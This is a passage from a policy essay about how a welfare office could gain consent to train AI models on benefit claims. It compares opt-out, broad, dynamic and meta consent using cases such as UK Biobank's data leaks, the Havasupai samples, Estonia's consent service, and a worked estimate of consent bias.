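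Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked the health authorities to keep her dead father's records out of Iceland's planned health database, and sued when they refused. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't act on her father's behalf but had an interest of her own, because his records could reveal inherited traits she might share. It also found that coding the names wasn't enough. Details such as age, home town, marital status and education could still identify people in such a small country, and the law did too little to prevent it. The database was never built.

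The ruling suggests that agencies cannot offer an opt-out in place of good security, because the law still had to protect the other 93%, who had not refused. It also supports removing relatives' details from benefit claims used for training.

| Scheme | What an opt-out stops | Share who opted out |
|---|---|---|
| England, national data opt-out | Research and planning with confidential health information, with exceptions | 5.7% (June 2026) |
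| Australia, My Health Record | The creation of an online health record | 9.9% (January 2019) |
| Germany, electronic patient record | The creation of an electronic record | About 5% (2025) |
| Iceland, health database | The entry of health records into a company's database | About 7% (2003) |

People were refusing different things, and in Australia and Germany refusing also meant going without a service, so these figures don't measure opposition to AI training. A welfare office could still reasonably plan for 5 to 10% of people to opt out, and for a sudden jump if newspapers cover its project.

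### Choices for the welfare office

The office first has to decide how many separate opt-outs to offer. In a large British survey that Understanding Patient Data cites, 89% supported a single mechanism for health data choices, and England's overlapping opt-outs illustrate the problem with having several. But with a single opt-out, someone who objects to one contractor can only opt out of everything, so the office also loses that person's records for later projects.

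Two boxes would suit the early-help model. Ticking the first would keep a claim out of this model, including its yearly rebuilds, and ticking the second would keep it out of any model the office trains later. More boxes would bring back the confusion, and the office would need a very clear reason for each. The form should also say that a person who opts out of training will still get a score if they claim again, unless the office offers a separate way to refuse scoring.

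By default the office uses the claims of people who don't reply, but it needn't use everything in them. It could leave out caseworkers' free-text notes for everyone. It could also leave out the claims of people whose letters came back unopened, if there are few enough of them. It should do this only after trying other ways to reach them, because the people who move most often would be missing from the training data. Caseworkers shouldn't be able to opt people out in bulk, as some English GP practices seem to have done.

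A refusal should apply to any new claim the person makes. Refusals that arrive after the deadline can take effect at the next rebuild, if the letter says so.

Everyone who returns the form should get a receipt stating what they have refused and what will continue. This costs little and would prevent much of the false belief found in the British polls. Before each yearly rebuild, the office should also remind all former claimants it can reach, including those who never replied, of the choice on file and give them one link to change it in either direction. Writing only to those who had refused, to ask them to reconsider, would pressure people who had already answered.

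## Asking once for broad consent

Instead of offering an opt-out, the welfare office could ask people once for broad consent, which covers a range of later projects. The idea comes from biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for decades so that researchers can use them in studies that nobody has designed yet.

A biobank can't describe every project to every volunteer the way a hospital can describe a drug trial to its patients. UK Biobank, a British charity, recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and researchers have since run about 7,000 projects on their data, according to medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*. If it had asked every volunteer about every project, each would have received nine or ten requests a week since researchers first got access in 2012.

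*From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of biobanking guidelines, describes broad consent as the internationally endorsed default. It is narrower than "blanket" consent, which sets no limits. Under broad consent, a biobank offers ethics review, rules on who may use the data and for what, and a right to withdraw, instead of details about each study.

Few people use the right to withdraw. UK Biobank (2026) reports that about 2,000 volunteers, or 0.4% of those who joined, had withdrawn completely by spring 2026. Another 10,000 had asked it to stop contacting them but let researchers keep using their data. The philosopher Barn (2025) points out in *Consent and its discontents* that volunteers can make good use of the right only if they keep track of which projects UK Biobank approves. Withdrawing also doesn't remove their data from finished studies.

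### Agreeing to unknown uses

Critics say that consent is informed only if people know what they are agreeing to, and nobody can know what a study that doesn't exist yet will involve. Barn adds the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people always consent to something under a particular description. If the description misleads them, their consent doesn't cover what the researchers actually do.

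Defenders answer that people can make an informed decision to let somebody else decide, as the ethicist Mark Sheehan argued in 2011. A patient can appoint her sister to make medical decisions for her without knowing what those decisions will be, because she knows her sister. On this view, a biobank volunteer needs to know who will choose the studies, what rules they must follow and how to withdraw.

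The best evidence for defenders of broad consent comes from UK Biobank, which wanted to use tissue samples that hospitals had kept from volunteers' biopsies. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, thought UK Biobank might have to ask for consent again, because the form didn't mention tissue and only about half of the volunteers in a survey had realised that their medical records might include it. Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *The research relationship*, then held 12 focus groups with 94 volunteers. Many had forgotten what they signed, but they still didn't want to be asked again. They thought choosing studies was UK Biobank's job, and some worried that repeated requests would drive people out of the study.

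The participants were probably some of UK Biobank's keenest volunteers, all but four of them were white, and a member of its staff attended every group. The groups met in 2022 and 2023, before the worst publicity, and one participant took comfort that "there hasn't been any scandal about Biobank that I've noticed". So the findings show that people will let an organisation they trust make the decision, but not that they don't care what happens to their data.

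If volunteers consent to a form of governance, changes to that governance matter as much as changes to the research. An independent ethics council used to oversee UK Biobank, but according to Barn, an in-house committee has replaced it. This should trouble defenders of broad consent more than it troubles critics, because defenders hold that the oversight is what volunteers agreed to. A biobank that weakens its oversight should at least write to volunteers and remind them that they can leave.

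### The Common Rule's broad consent option

The Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people in the United States, has had a broad consent option since 2018. Researchers ask once for permission to reuse identifiable records or samples, and an ethics board usually checks whether each new use fits that permission, as *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* explains.

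The form must describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect the studies later done under it. It must also state what the institution will store, for how long (which can be indefinitely) and who may receive it. Unless the institution plans to tell people about each study, the form must warn them that they won't be told the details and might have refused some of the studies.

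Many universities announced that they would not offer this option, mainly because an ethics board loses its usual power to waive consent for the identifiable records of anyone who has refused broad consent. A hospital that asks must therefore track every refusal across all its records, while one that never asks can still apply for a waiver. Researchers can also avoid asking by removing the identifiers, after which the Common Rule usually doesn't apply. Broad consent in the ordinary sense is still spreading, according to *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms*, so the failure is specific to this legal option.

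An American welfare agency would rarely need broad consent, because the Common Rule exempts most federal studies of public benefit programmes, and building a tool for caseworkers may not count as research. In the EU, Recital 33 of the GDPR lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research", but that doesn't cover a model that scores claimants. Broad consent there would therefore be an added safeguard, and the legal ground would be the agency's public task.

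### Whether a 2006 form covers AI training

UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006) has seven statements for volunteers to accept on a touchscreen. In one, they give access to their medical records and permit long-term use of information about them "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". The stated aim is better "prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness" and "the promotion of health throughout society". The form doesn't mention AI, algorithms or software.

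This wording arguably covers AI training because it limits the purpose and leaves the method open. Statisticians were already fitting prediction models by computer in 2006, and nobody thought they needed separate permission for each technique. UK Biobank's *Further information leaflet* also warned volunteers that "it is impossible to predict all of the uses" of their samples. The charity's current policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, treats AI as a reasonable and inevitable way to do research.

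Barn's objection is based on what volunteers would have expected. The leaflets' examples of company access were about finding new treatments, but UK Biobank also approved projects in which insurance firms trained risk-prediction algorithms. A leaflet included a promise that insurers "will not be given any individual's information". Many people took this to mean that insurers would get no data at all, but it meant that they would get no identifiable data. UK Biobank replied that assessing disease risk more accurately is health-related research in the public interest.

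Embryo screening is further from what the leaflets described. One researcher who used the data to study traits including height and cognitive ability later co-founded a company that screens embryos for parents having IVF. Another approved user, Heliospect Genomics, claimed in 2024 that its method could raise a future child's IQ by more than six points.

Barn infers from the documents what volunteers understood, without interviewing them. But people protested when they learned about the insurers, and respondents to a consultation on UK Biobank's early ethics framework had already raised concerns about insurance research. The organisers could have put the example in the leaflet.

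Another objection is that volunteers were told they could withdraw at any time, and that promise is harder to keep once a model has learned from their records. *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* argues that consent forms must explicitly cover large language models and tell people that training is practically irreversible.

I think the 2006 form covers a model that predicts disease for medical research, even a very complicated one. I doubt it covers a model that an insurer uses to set prices. It can't reasonably cover a generative model that reproduces volunteers' records for anyone who asks.

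UK Biobank lets researchers share a trained model unless it could retrieve or generate data about individual participants, and it bars them from feeding participants' data into a publicly available generative model. A weakness of this policy is that the researcher who wants to share a model also judges whether it could leak participants' data. UK LLC (2026), which holds linked data from long-running British studies, lets researchers use AI methods but doesn't currently let any model leave its secure environment. This protects participants better, but it also prevents hospitals from using good models trained there.

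The Human Tissue Authority asked whether volunteers would be surprised, which suggests a cheap way to settle the uncertain cases. A biobank or a welfare office could describe a planned model to a few hundred people who signed the form, and ask for fresh consent if a large share would not have expected it.

### UK Biobank data online and for sale

In March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had repeatedly posted UK Biobank data on code-sharing websites by accident while publishing the software behind their papers. Rocher and Morley write in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses for over 400,000 people. medConfidential says there were more than 500 postings and that UK Biobank admits this privately.

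The files contained no names, but Digital Health News' *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses using her month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), told volunteers in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because she had given the newspaper the details herself. Her cooperation matters less than he suggests, because a relative or former employer might know the same facts about somebody who hadn't agreed to the experiment. Collins is right that there is no known case of anyone identifying a volunteer against their will.

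On 14 April an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data were on sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings that mentioned it. Most were for analysis services or public statistics, but three seemed to offer volunteers' records. At least one appeared to cover all 500,000 people, the minister Ian Murray told parliament (Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). Hospitals in China were approved to access the data. In two of the three cases, an unregistered person had used a registered colleague's account. Alibaba, which owns the site, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

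UK Biobank moved most researchers onto a secure platform in 2024 and blocked them from downloading its files. They could still download their own results, and the platform did not check whether a "results" file contained rows of volunteers' data. In 2025, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed not to put GP records on the platform until it had such a check. So they knew about the gap, but left half a million people's other health data on the platform without that check.

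Murray stressed that the data came only from people who had given "explicit consent that this data can be used". This is a poor defence because the volunteers had agreed to use by approved researchers under contract, and the sellers were neither approved nor doing research. If consent to unknown studies is acceptable because of the controls around them, it is hard to appeal to that consent when the controls fail.

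UK Biobank closed the platform, apologised and wrote to the roughly 425,000 volunteers it could reach. It received some 1,700 calls and emails about the incident in the first month, and its oversight committee described withdrawals as "relatively low". Withdrawing wouldn't have recovered the copies that researchers had already downloaded. According to medConfidential, citing the committee's report, about 700 of some 1,500 institutions had not confirmed deleting their copies. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that the charity planned to reopen the platform in phases from September 2026.

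### Samples used beyond the agreement

From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a very high rate of diabetes. Members understood that the study was about diabetes, but the form they signed referred more vaguely to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. A member learned of these other uses at a doctoral student's presentation in 2003.

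The tribe and some of its members sued. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2008, and in 2010 the university's governing board paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples. No court decided whether the form covered the extra studies. It arguably covered schizophrenia, a behavioural or medical disorder, but migration is neither. The case supports Barn's point that people judge the scope of a form by the examples they hear, and a lawyer's reading of the wording won't repair the relationship afterwards.

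Nearly every baby in the United States has a heel-prick test for rare diseases, and many states keep the leftover dried blood. The lawsuits over these blood spots involved agencies that hadn't asked for consent at all.

| State | What the state did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Stored spots from 2002 without asking parents, and gave some to a military DNA laboratory | Settled in 2009 and destroyed more than five million samples; the state now asks parents before using spots for outside research |
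| Minnesota | Stored spots and allowed research on them without written consent | The state supreme court ruled in 2011 that its genetic privacy law required consent; the state destroyed about 1.1 million samples in 2014, then changed the law to an opt-out |
| Michigan | Stored spots for decades; since 2010 it has asked parents once for permission to use them in health research | A federal judge ruled for a group of parents, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2025 and found no breach of the constitution |

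The parents in Minnesota won because their state had a specific law on genetic information, while those in Michigan had to rely on the constitution and lost. An agency in a state without such a law might therefore win in court. But Texas and Minnesota together destroyed more than six million samples, and they could probably have kept many of them by asking parents at the start. Michigan's single request is broad consent run by a government department, which makes it a closer model for a welfare office than UK Biobank.

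### England opens the pandemic GP dataset

Many people who join medical studies agree to share their GP records, but the studies never receive them. In England each practice is legally responsible for its patients' records, so it had to check every volunteer's consent before releasing them. In February 2026, to get round this, the health secretary issued the GPES Data for Consented Research Directions, named after the service that extracts GP data.

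The Directions order NHS England to share records from the pandemic GP dataset, which was also used to train the Foresight model, with studies unrelated to Covid. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026) sets out the conditions. A study may receive a participant's records only if that person gave explicit consent or, if they lack mental capacity, the law on capacity allows the research. It may give other researchers access only through a secure data environment. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England are seeking approval. GP practices can't refuse, and they don't have to do anything because NHS England already holds the data.

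The joint GP IT committee objected that the government had not consulted it properly, and that reusing the dataset without asking patients could damage fragile public trust (Digital Health News, *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*, 2025). When the Directions were published, the BMA's David Wrigley said the data had been meant only for the pandemic. In Pulse's *GP patient data to be made available for research*, he also noted that volunteers had given UK Biobank their consent some twenty years earlier, and asked for clear notices to patients in the NHS app. The RCGP was more positive, saying it had long supported sharing where patients gave specific consent. medConfidential went much further, arguing in *The Biobank Direction* (2025) that the health secretary was directing the NHS to lie to patients.

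The health department replied that it would share data only for people who had explicitly agreed. It said it had consulted GP representatives for 18 months and that the scheme spared busy practices the work. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, supported the scheme after reviewing how the three studies obtained consent, and called reuse of the existing dataset the most pragmatic way to respect people's choices. NHS England had also audited the consent procedures, and a group that included BMA and RCGP representatives was satisfied with the result.

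The main dispute was therefore over the promise attached to the dataset. The Directions carry out a choice that volunteers made. Other patients lose nothing directly, because their records stay with NHS England, but they have seen ministers widen the dataset's pandemic-only purpose by order. medConfidential says that officials are still discussing research access to the records of people who never volunteered. If that access is granted, the doctors' warning will look much better founded than it does now.

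The scheme also has to deal with people who made conflicting choices. According to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service*, explicit consent to a study overrides the national data opt-out but not the GP opt-out, because the pandemic dataset excludes those patients. Someone who joined UK Biobank in 2008 and sent in a GP opt-out in 2021 will therefore be missing from the GP data, even if they opted out only because of that year's database.

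NHS England collects the data under a legal obligation and shares them as a public task. Consent is an additional condition, not the legal basis for either.

### Clauses for a form that covers AI training

A welfare office could ask for broad consent when it closes a claim and no payment depends on the answer. Asking retrospectively would lose most old claims. Each clause below deals with a problem from the cases above. The wording is invented.

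| Clause | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | "We will use your claim to build tools that help our staff offer support. We will never use it to build tools for fraud checks or for cutting payments." | The Havasupai form was vague enough to stretch |
| AI training | "This includes training AI models, which are computer programs that learn patterns from many past claims." | The 2006 form names no methods |
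| Least popular use | "For example, a private company may build a model for us that scores people who claim, including you if you claim again." | UK Biobank's leaflets mentioned new treatments but not insurers |
| Models that leave | "We may give a finished model to another public agency, but only after outside experts have tested whether it can reveal your details." | Researchers judge for themselves whether a model could leak |
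| Security | "Nobody may take claims off our computers, and we check every file that leaves. If your data get out, we will tell you within two weeks." | The platform had no check on results files |
| Oversight | "A committee with a majority of outside members approves each project. We will write to you if this changes." | UK Biobank's independent council gave way to an in-house committee |
| Unknown projects | "We won't ask you about each project, and you might have refused some of them. We list them all on our website." | People assume that they would hear about each study |
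| Withdrawal | "You can withdraw at any time. We will leave your claim out of new training, but we may not be able to remove it from models we have already built." | Volunteers may expect withdrawal to undo everything |
| Other choices | "Saying yes here replaces any earlier opt-out from training. If you don't want that, say no." | Consent and opt-outs conflict in England |
| End date | "Your permission ends after ten years unless you renew it." | Biobanks rely on signatures that are twenty years old |

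The office will get fewer signatures if the consent form includes the clause on the least popular use, and it should accept that. Otherwise, people who would have refused because of the private company would learn of its involvement from a newspaper.

An office can't add these clauses to forms that people have already signed. If a new model clearly fits the old purpose and wouldn't surprise most signers, a letter explaining the model and offering an easy way to withdraw should be enough. If the model would score the signers and the old form didn't mention scoring, the office should ask for their consent again.

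## Asking again over time with dynamic consent

Under broad consent, people sign once, so the welfare office has to contact everyone again when it plans a project the form doesn't cover. Dynamic consent keeps the form online, where people can change their answers as new uses come up.

In *Dynamic consent* (2014), Kaye, Whitley and colleagues argued that medical research had become digital and global while consent was still on paper and tied to national rules. They proposed a personal online interface where patients and researchers could keep in touch. Those patients would be part of a research network, but the former claimants in the welfare office's files never joined one. The office therefore needs to know how many of them would register and how many would return after registering.

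### From login to extraction

Suppose the office wants to train a second model, which predicts rent arrears, and asks former claimants through a dynamic consent system.

The system first has to confirm who is logging in, or a stranger could read someone's claim history and refuse consent in their name. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) runs a national consent service that accepts only an ID card or one of two secure phone-based logins, according to RIA's *Data consent service*. A looser check would let more people use the service, but would also let in some impostors.

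The former claimant then sets her preferences. CTRL, a platform built by the research network Australian Genomics, gave patients 17 optional questions to answer with "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure". Some were about which health findings patients wanted to hear about, and others were about which organisations could reuse their data and for what kind of research.

When the office registers the rent model, the software compares it with everyone's settings to determine whom to ask, whom only to tell and whose claims to leave out. The comparison works only if the project description and the settings use the same categories. CTRL's questions follow an international standard for describing permitted uses of genomic data, but the office would probably have to write its own categories for benefit records.

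The former claimant gets a message about the rent model and answers it. The system should store her answer with the date and the exact wording of the request, and keep her earlier answers. Otherwise nobody can check later what she had agreed to when the office copied her claim.

The last step is to enforce the claimant's choices. In Estonia, the database that holds the records checks for valid consent when it issues them. The welfare office would need the same check, as it would for an opt-out. An office could easily neglect this step, since claimants see the same settings page whether or not the extraction software reads their settings. Changing a setting after the extraction affects only the next training set.

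### What three research projects found

The CHRIS study, which follows the health of adults in a rural valley in South Tyrol, northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* describes how participants receive a brochure at home and watch a nine-minute film at the study centre, where they can ask an assistant questions. They then complete the consent form on a screen. They must accept seven points to take part. They can later change their answers on five others, online or by phone, including whether the study may share their data and what should happen to the data when they die.

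*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 people had joined the study by 2018, against a target of 10,000. Of these, 99.7% let the study share their coded data with research partners. Only 22 people, about one in 600, changed any setting between 2011 and 2018. Half of those changes came within 18 days of signing, so many were probably second thoughts about the form rather than reactions to new research. The most common change concerned whether to be told about health findings.

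Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes to consent choices as the study shares more data, and participants they surveyed in 2014 valued being able to change their minds. People can reasonably value this option even if they never use it, but CHRIS gives them few occasions to do so. The consent covers research on heart, brain, metabolic and cancer health, and participants agree to 30 years of storage. In practice, CHRIS uses broad consent, with five settings that participants can change and good newsletters.

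Australian Genomics tested whether people would register separately for a dynamic consent system called CTRL. It offered CTRL to patients with inherited heart conditions who had already joined a genome-sequencing study of about 600 people. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CTRL*, found that 35 of the 226 patients told about it at their recruitment appointment registered (15.5%), as did 56 of the 474 whom the team emailed later (11.8%). Of the 86 users whose visits the team could trace, 67 logged in only once. Nobody returned to change an answer between March 2020 and July 2022.

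About 82% of the users would let universities reuse their data, 70% would let government do so and 45% would let companies. They stated these preferences in one visit of about ten minutes. Almost two-thirds asked for an alert whenever the project shared their data. The team has since emailed 50 of these people, five of them twice, and none has logged back in.

RUDY, a British study of rare diseases that began in 2014, has the keenest participants. Patients sign up online and complete questionnaires every six months. *The practice of active patient involvement in rare disease research using ICT* puts registrations at 2,708 by April 2020. But *The RUDY study* attributes part of its success to "a uniquely motivated group", since these patients often meet doctors who have never seen their disease. A Japanese version registered 23 people in two and a half years, according to Haas and colleagues.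 The British total doesn't show how many patients changed their settings. The questionnaires also give patients a regular reason to log in, which a former claimant wouldn't have.

None of these results comes from a randomised comparison. Everyone in CHRIS and RUDY used dynamic consent, so neither study has a comparison group. CTRL had non-users, but recruiters largely decided whom to invite and patients decided whether to register. Its surveys found no significant difference between users and non-users in trust, satisfaction, regret or knowledge, but too few people responded to rule out a real difference.

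Mascalzoni and colleagues cite a randomised trial of interactive multimedia consent for biobanks in support of using films and similar materials to improve understanding. The trial is a good reason to put a short film before the welfare office's form, but it doesn't show that asking people again every year makes them trust the office more.

Even if few people use their consent settings, a minority may care a lot about them. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reports on an Australian project that screened couples for inherited conditions. Overall, 82% of participants agreed to share data for health research, but only 32% did so among couples who had contacted the team with questions about data. Those people would gain most from detailed settings. The office could offer them these settings without designing the whole system as if everyone were like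 them.

### Fatigue and responsibility

In 2013, the Norwegian ethicists Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg argued that the repeated requests in dynamic consent would tire people until consent became trivial. They also thought dynamic consent shifted ethical responsibility onto participants, who would have to judge projects that an ethics committee could judge better. They preferred broad consent with competent ethics review and active efforts to inform participants about the research.

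Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that such critics misunderstand how dynamic consent works in practice. CHRIS has strong oversight, and participants make their choices within the limits it sets. This answers the point about responsibility quite well, because a committee can reject a bad project before anyone receives a request. The reply on fatigue is less convincing. CHRIS follows people's contact preferences and doesn't overwhelm them, but largely because it doesn't ask about every study, and Steinsbekk and colleagues were objecting to systems that do.

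Haas and colleagues report no consent fatigue in CTRL. More than 90% of users finished the questions, and nobody asked for less contact. But the team had deliberately kept contact to a minimum, and one or two emails in two years are unlikely to tire anyone. People who disliked such requests were also more likely to be among the 85% who never registered. The lack of response to the 50 alerts could mean that people were content or that they had stopped reading.

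The argument about responsibility is more serious for a welfare office than for a biobank. If the office later sends a bailiff's warning to the wrong people because of the rent model, it might point out that they had agreed to the training. That is a poor defence, because they agreed with a click and could not inspect the model. The office should say in advance that it won't use their consent this way.

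### Meta consent and the Danish app

Meta consent, which Ploug favours and developed with the ethicist Søren Holm, is meant to reduce the number of requests. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) worry about "routinisation", where people accept or refuse out of habit. Their model offers four settings for each kind of data or research: never allow it, ask about every project, ask only about broad categories, or always allow it. People can change their settings at any time and get regular reminders to review them.

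They tested a smartphone app in May 2016 on 1,000 adults drawn at random from a Danish polling panel, matched to the population by age, sex and region. Of these, 188 had no suitable device, 407 declined, and 221 completed the app. Half of the users finished within about four and a half minutes, and 89% thought it important that Danes should have such a choice. Their settings varied with who was doing the research:

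| Use of data | Never | Ask every time | Ask rarely | Always allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| International research | 3.2% | 54.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Private commercial research | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

Very few people refused all uses, even by companies. But people who choose "ask every time" have to answer later requests, and the study didn't test whether they would, because their choices had no real effect. CTRL suggests that many wouldn't. The random sample makes the Danish figures better evidence about the public than CTRL's, though the 221 people who finished were somewhat better educated than the average Dane and probably more comfortable with apps. Ploug and Holm didn't randomly assign people to different consent models, so their study can't show whether meta consent is better than a simple opt-out.

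The settings can also conflict. Someone might choose to always allow research on their patient record but never allow commercial research, and then a company applies to use patient records. The office would need a published rule for such cases, and the stricter setting should apply. Otherwise, a person's general permission for research could override their refusal to share data with companies.

### Moving from volunteers to a whole population

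A state would need infrastructure to store everyone's settings, generate requests and deliver them. Ploug and Holm think this would be fairly easy in countries such as Denmark and Norway, where each person has an identity number and an official electronic mailbox. Estonia already has much of this infrastructure.

Estonia's consent service lets people allow the state to pass their records to a company. RIA's *The consent service allows companies to ask the state for your data* describes the first case, in which the tax board shared data with Inbank, a lender. The customer starts on the company's website, goes to the state portal to agree or refuse, and then returns. The portal shows every consent she has given, how long it lasts and when somebody used it, and she can withdraw it there. More than 20 companies used the service in 2024.

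*Estonia's consent layer*, an analysis of system logs by the software company Nortal, reports about 103,000 requests a day to the country's consent system between December 2025 and May 2026. These requests are automated checks for permission, so the figure doesn't show how often people make consent decisions. Nortal infers that many of the checks found no consent on file.

The service shows that a state can handle login, records and enforcement for its whole population, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would answer requests about training. An Estonian who wants a loan is already on the bank's website and gets something for agreeing, whereas a former claimant would get a message about an old claim and gain nothing by opening it.

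The loan applicant's motive to consent can also become pressure. *Arvamus avaliku teabe seaduse ja keeleseaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõule* (2024), a critical opinion on the bill to give the service a legal basis, warns that consent could become a condition of getting many services. It cites risks that the economy ministry had listed in a tender, such as insurers offering a lower price for direct access to records. It also objects that the state presents the service as secure while its standard terms exclude liability for what companies do with the data. A welfare office that asks about AI training while someone is applying for a benefit would get more answers than it would by email, but because applicants would feel pressure to agree.

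Estonia's other tool, the Data Tracker, shows people what public bodies have done with their data. Each database owner has to build its own connection to the tracker, according to RIA's *Data tracker*. In December 2025, the justice ministry was consulting on making the tracker compulsory. Statistics Estonia (Statistikaamet) objected in *Arvamus avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsuse osas* (2025). It argued that the duty would not legally apply to its datasets, and that bulk processing of pseudonymised records could produce thousands of useless entries.

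Training a model is bulk processing of this kind, so a tracker with that exemption could miss the use the former claimant most needs to see. The complaint about thousands of entries is fair, but the office can avoid them by recording each project once, with an entry such as "We used your 2019 claim to train the early-help model in June." That entry would give people notice even if they never set a preference.

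Few systems have added dynamic consent to records that an institution already holds. *A GDPR-Compliant Dynamic Consent Mobile Application* describes an attempt to do this for the Australasian diabetes data network, which had relied on a one-time opt-out, and says that no earlier system had focused on it. The paper also mentions a pilot by Michigan's blood spot programme, in which 187 people tested a consent website and strongly preferred active involvement. People who volunteer for such a test probably already want to be involved, so the result reveals little about parents who didn't volunteer.

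### The burden for the welfare office

Assume that the office runs 12 training projects a year, eight by itself and four with a company. If it asked everyone about everything, each person would get 12 requests a year. Meta consent would reduce that. If former claimants chose the same settings as the Danish users, treating the office's own projects as public research and the others as commercial, the average would be:

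(8 × 0.299) + (4 × 0.62) ≈ 4.9 requests per person per year

People who chose "ask every time" for both would still get all 12 requests, and those who always allowed both would get none. At five minutes a request, a million former claimants would spend about 400,000 hours a year answering, which is the full-time work of about 250 people and wouldn't appear in the office's budget.

Five requests a year from one office is tolerable. If ten public bodies did the same, people would get almost one a week, and Steinsbekk and colleagues would probably be right about fatigue. So agencies would need to share one settings page and limit the total number of requests. They would then have to choose which projects to ask people about.

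The office can cut the number of requests further by not treating every rebuild as a new project. If a person has already agreed to rebuilds, the office only needs to add a line to the tracker when it rebuilds the early-help model each year with newer claims. It should ask again if it adds a new kind of data, brings in a company, or wants to use the scores for something else. If it made such changes twice a year, nobody would get more than two requests a year.

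### What silence should count as

Most people won't answer, so the rule for people who don't reply will affect more claims than the settings will. Silence isn't consent under the GDPR, so the office should record these people as "no answer", never as "agreed", even where its public task lets it use their claims.

The office should also treat different kinds of silence differently:

| What the person has done | What to do with the claim |
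|---|---|
| Never opened an account | Apply the default the office has announced for everyone |
| Chose "ask every time" and didn't answer | Leave it out |
| Chose "ask rarely" or "always allow" | Use it for projects that the choice covers |
| Left the answer at "Not Sure" | Leave it out and contact the person once |
| Made a choice and later died | Follow the instructions they gave for this |

CTRL's team contacted the nine users who left every answer at "Not Sure", but doing the same for 90,000 people would be expensive. The row on deaths matters for ten-year-old claims because some claimants may have died since filing. CHRIS asks participants directly what should happen to their data after they die, and 86% let research continue with it, while 5% wanted it destroyed.

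The rule in the second row is awkward if the office's default is an opt-out. A person who ignored the office stays in the training data, while someone who chose "ask every time" is removed after missing one email. The rule is still right, because the second person told the office that she wanted to decide, but it could remove almost everyone who chose that setting. If CTRL's alerts had been requests for consent, and silence had meant no, the project would have lost all 50 people it wrote to. The alerts didn't ask for a reply, though, and some of those people would surely have answered a direct question.

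The office should send at least one reminder, preferably by a different route, before it treats silence as a refusal. Of 353 patients emailed about CTRL, a platform they had never heard of, 35 registered after the first message and another 14 after the second.

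## Estimating what refusals do to the data and the model

Some former claimants' records will be missing from the training set however the welfare office treats silence. People who agree usually differ from those who refuse or don't answer, and the resulting distortion is called consent bias. Ploug expects anyone who bases an argument on consent bias to show that it is likely, so the office needs a way to estimate it.

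### The size of the error

Take an average, such as the share of former claimants who fell behind with their rent. If some records are missing, the average in the remaining ones is wrong by:

error = share missing × (average among those included − average among those missing)

Suppose that 10% of all former claimants fell behind, and that the rate is 5 percentage points higher among people missing from the data than among the rest. If 5.7% opt out, the share of patients in England who have done so, the office sees a rate of 9.7%, which is about 0.3 points too low (0.057 × 5). If the office instead asks for consent and 21% agree, 79% are missing and the office sees a rate of 6.05%, which is 3.95 points too low (0.79 × 5).

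The gap may differ between the two cases, because people who take the trouble to opt out may be more unusual than people who ignore a letter. But for the opt-out to do as much damage as the opt-in, the gap would have to be about 69 points, with three-quarters of those who opted out behind with their rent, compared with 6% of everyone else.

The office can also find limits for the true rate without guessing the gap, by assuming first that none of the missing people fell behind and then that all of them did. With the opt-out, the rate must lie between 9.2% and 14.9%. With the opt-in, it could be anywhere from 1.3% to 80%.

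### Why more records don't help

It is tempting to think that 210,000 claims out of a million must be enough, whoever is missing. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why they aren't by writing the same error as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity the office is measuring, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value for that quantity and whether that person is in the data. The formula follows from algebra alone, without assumptions. In the opt-in example ρ is about −0.07, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible.

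The formula includes the share of records but not their number. An office with 21% of ten million claims would be just as wrong as one with 21% of a million, but its usual margin of error would be smaller, because that margin depends on the number of records. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Even the smaller office, with 210,000 claims, would report 6.05% plus or minus 0.1 points, when the true figure is 10%.

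One can also ask how large a random sample would have to be to give an equally accurate answer. For a million former claimants and the same 5-point gap, the results are:

| Arrangement | Claims in the data | Rate the office sees | Random sample of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, 5.7% refuse | 943,000 | 9.7% | About 11,000 people |
| Opt-in, two-thirds agree | 667,000 | 8.3% | About 320 people |
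| Opt-in, 21% agree | 210,000 | 6.05% | About 58 people |

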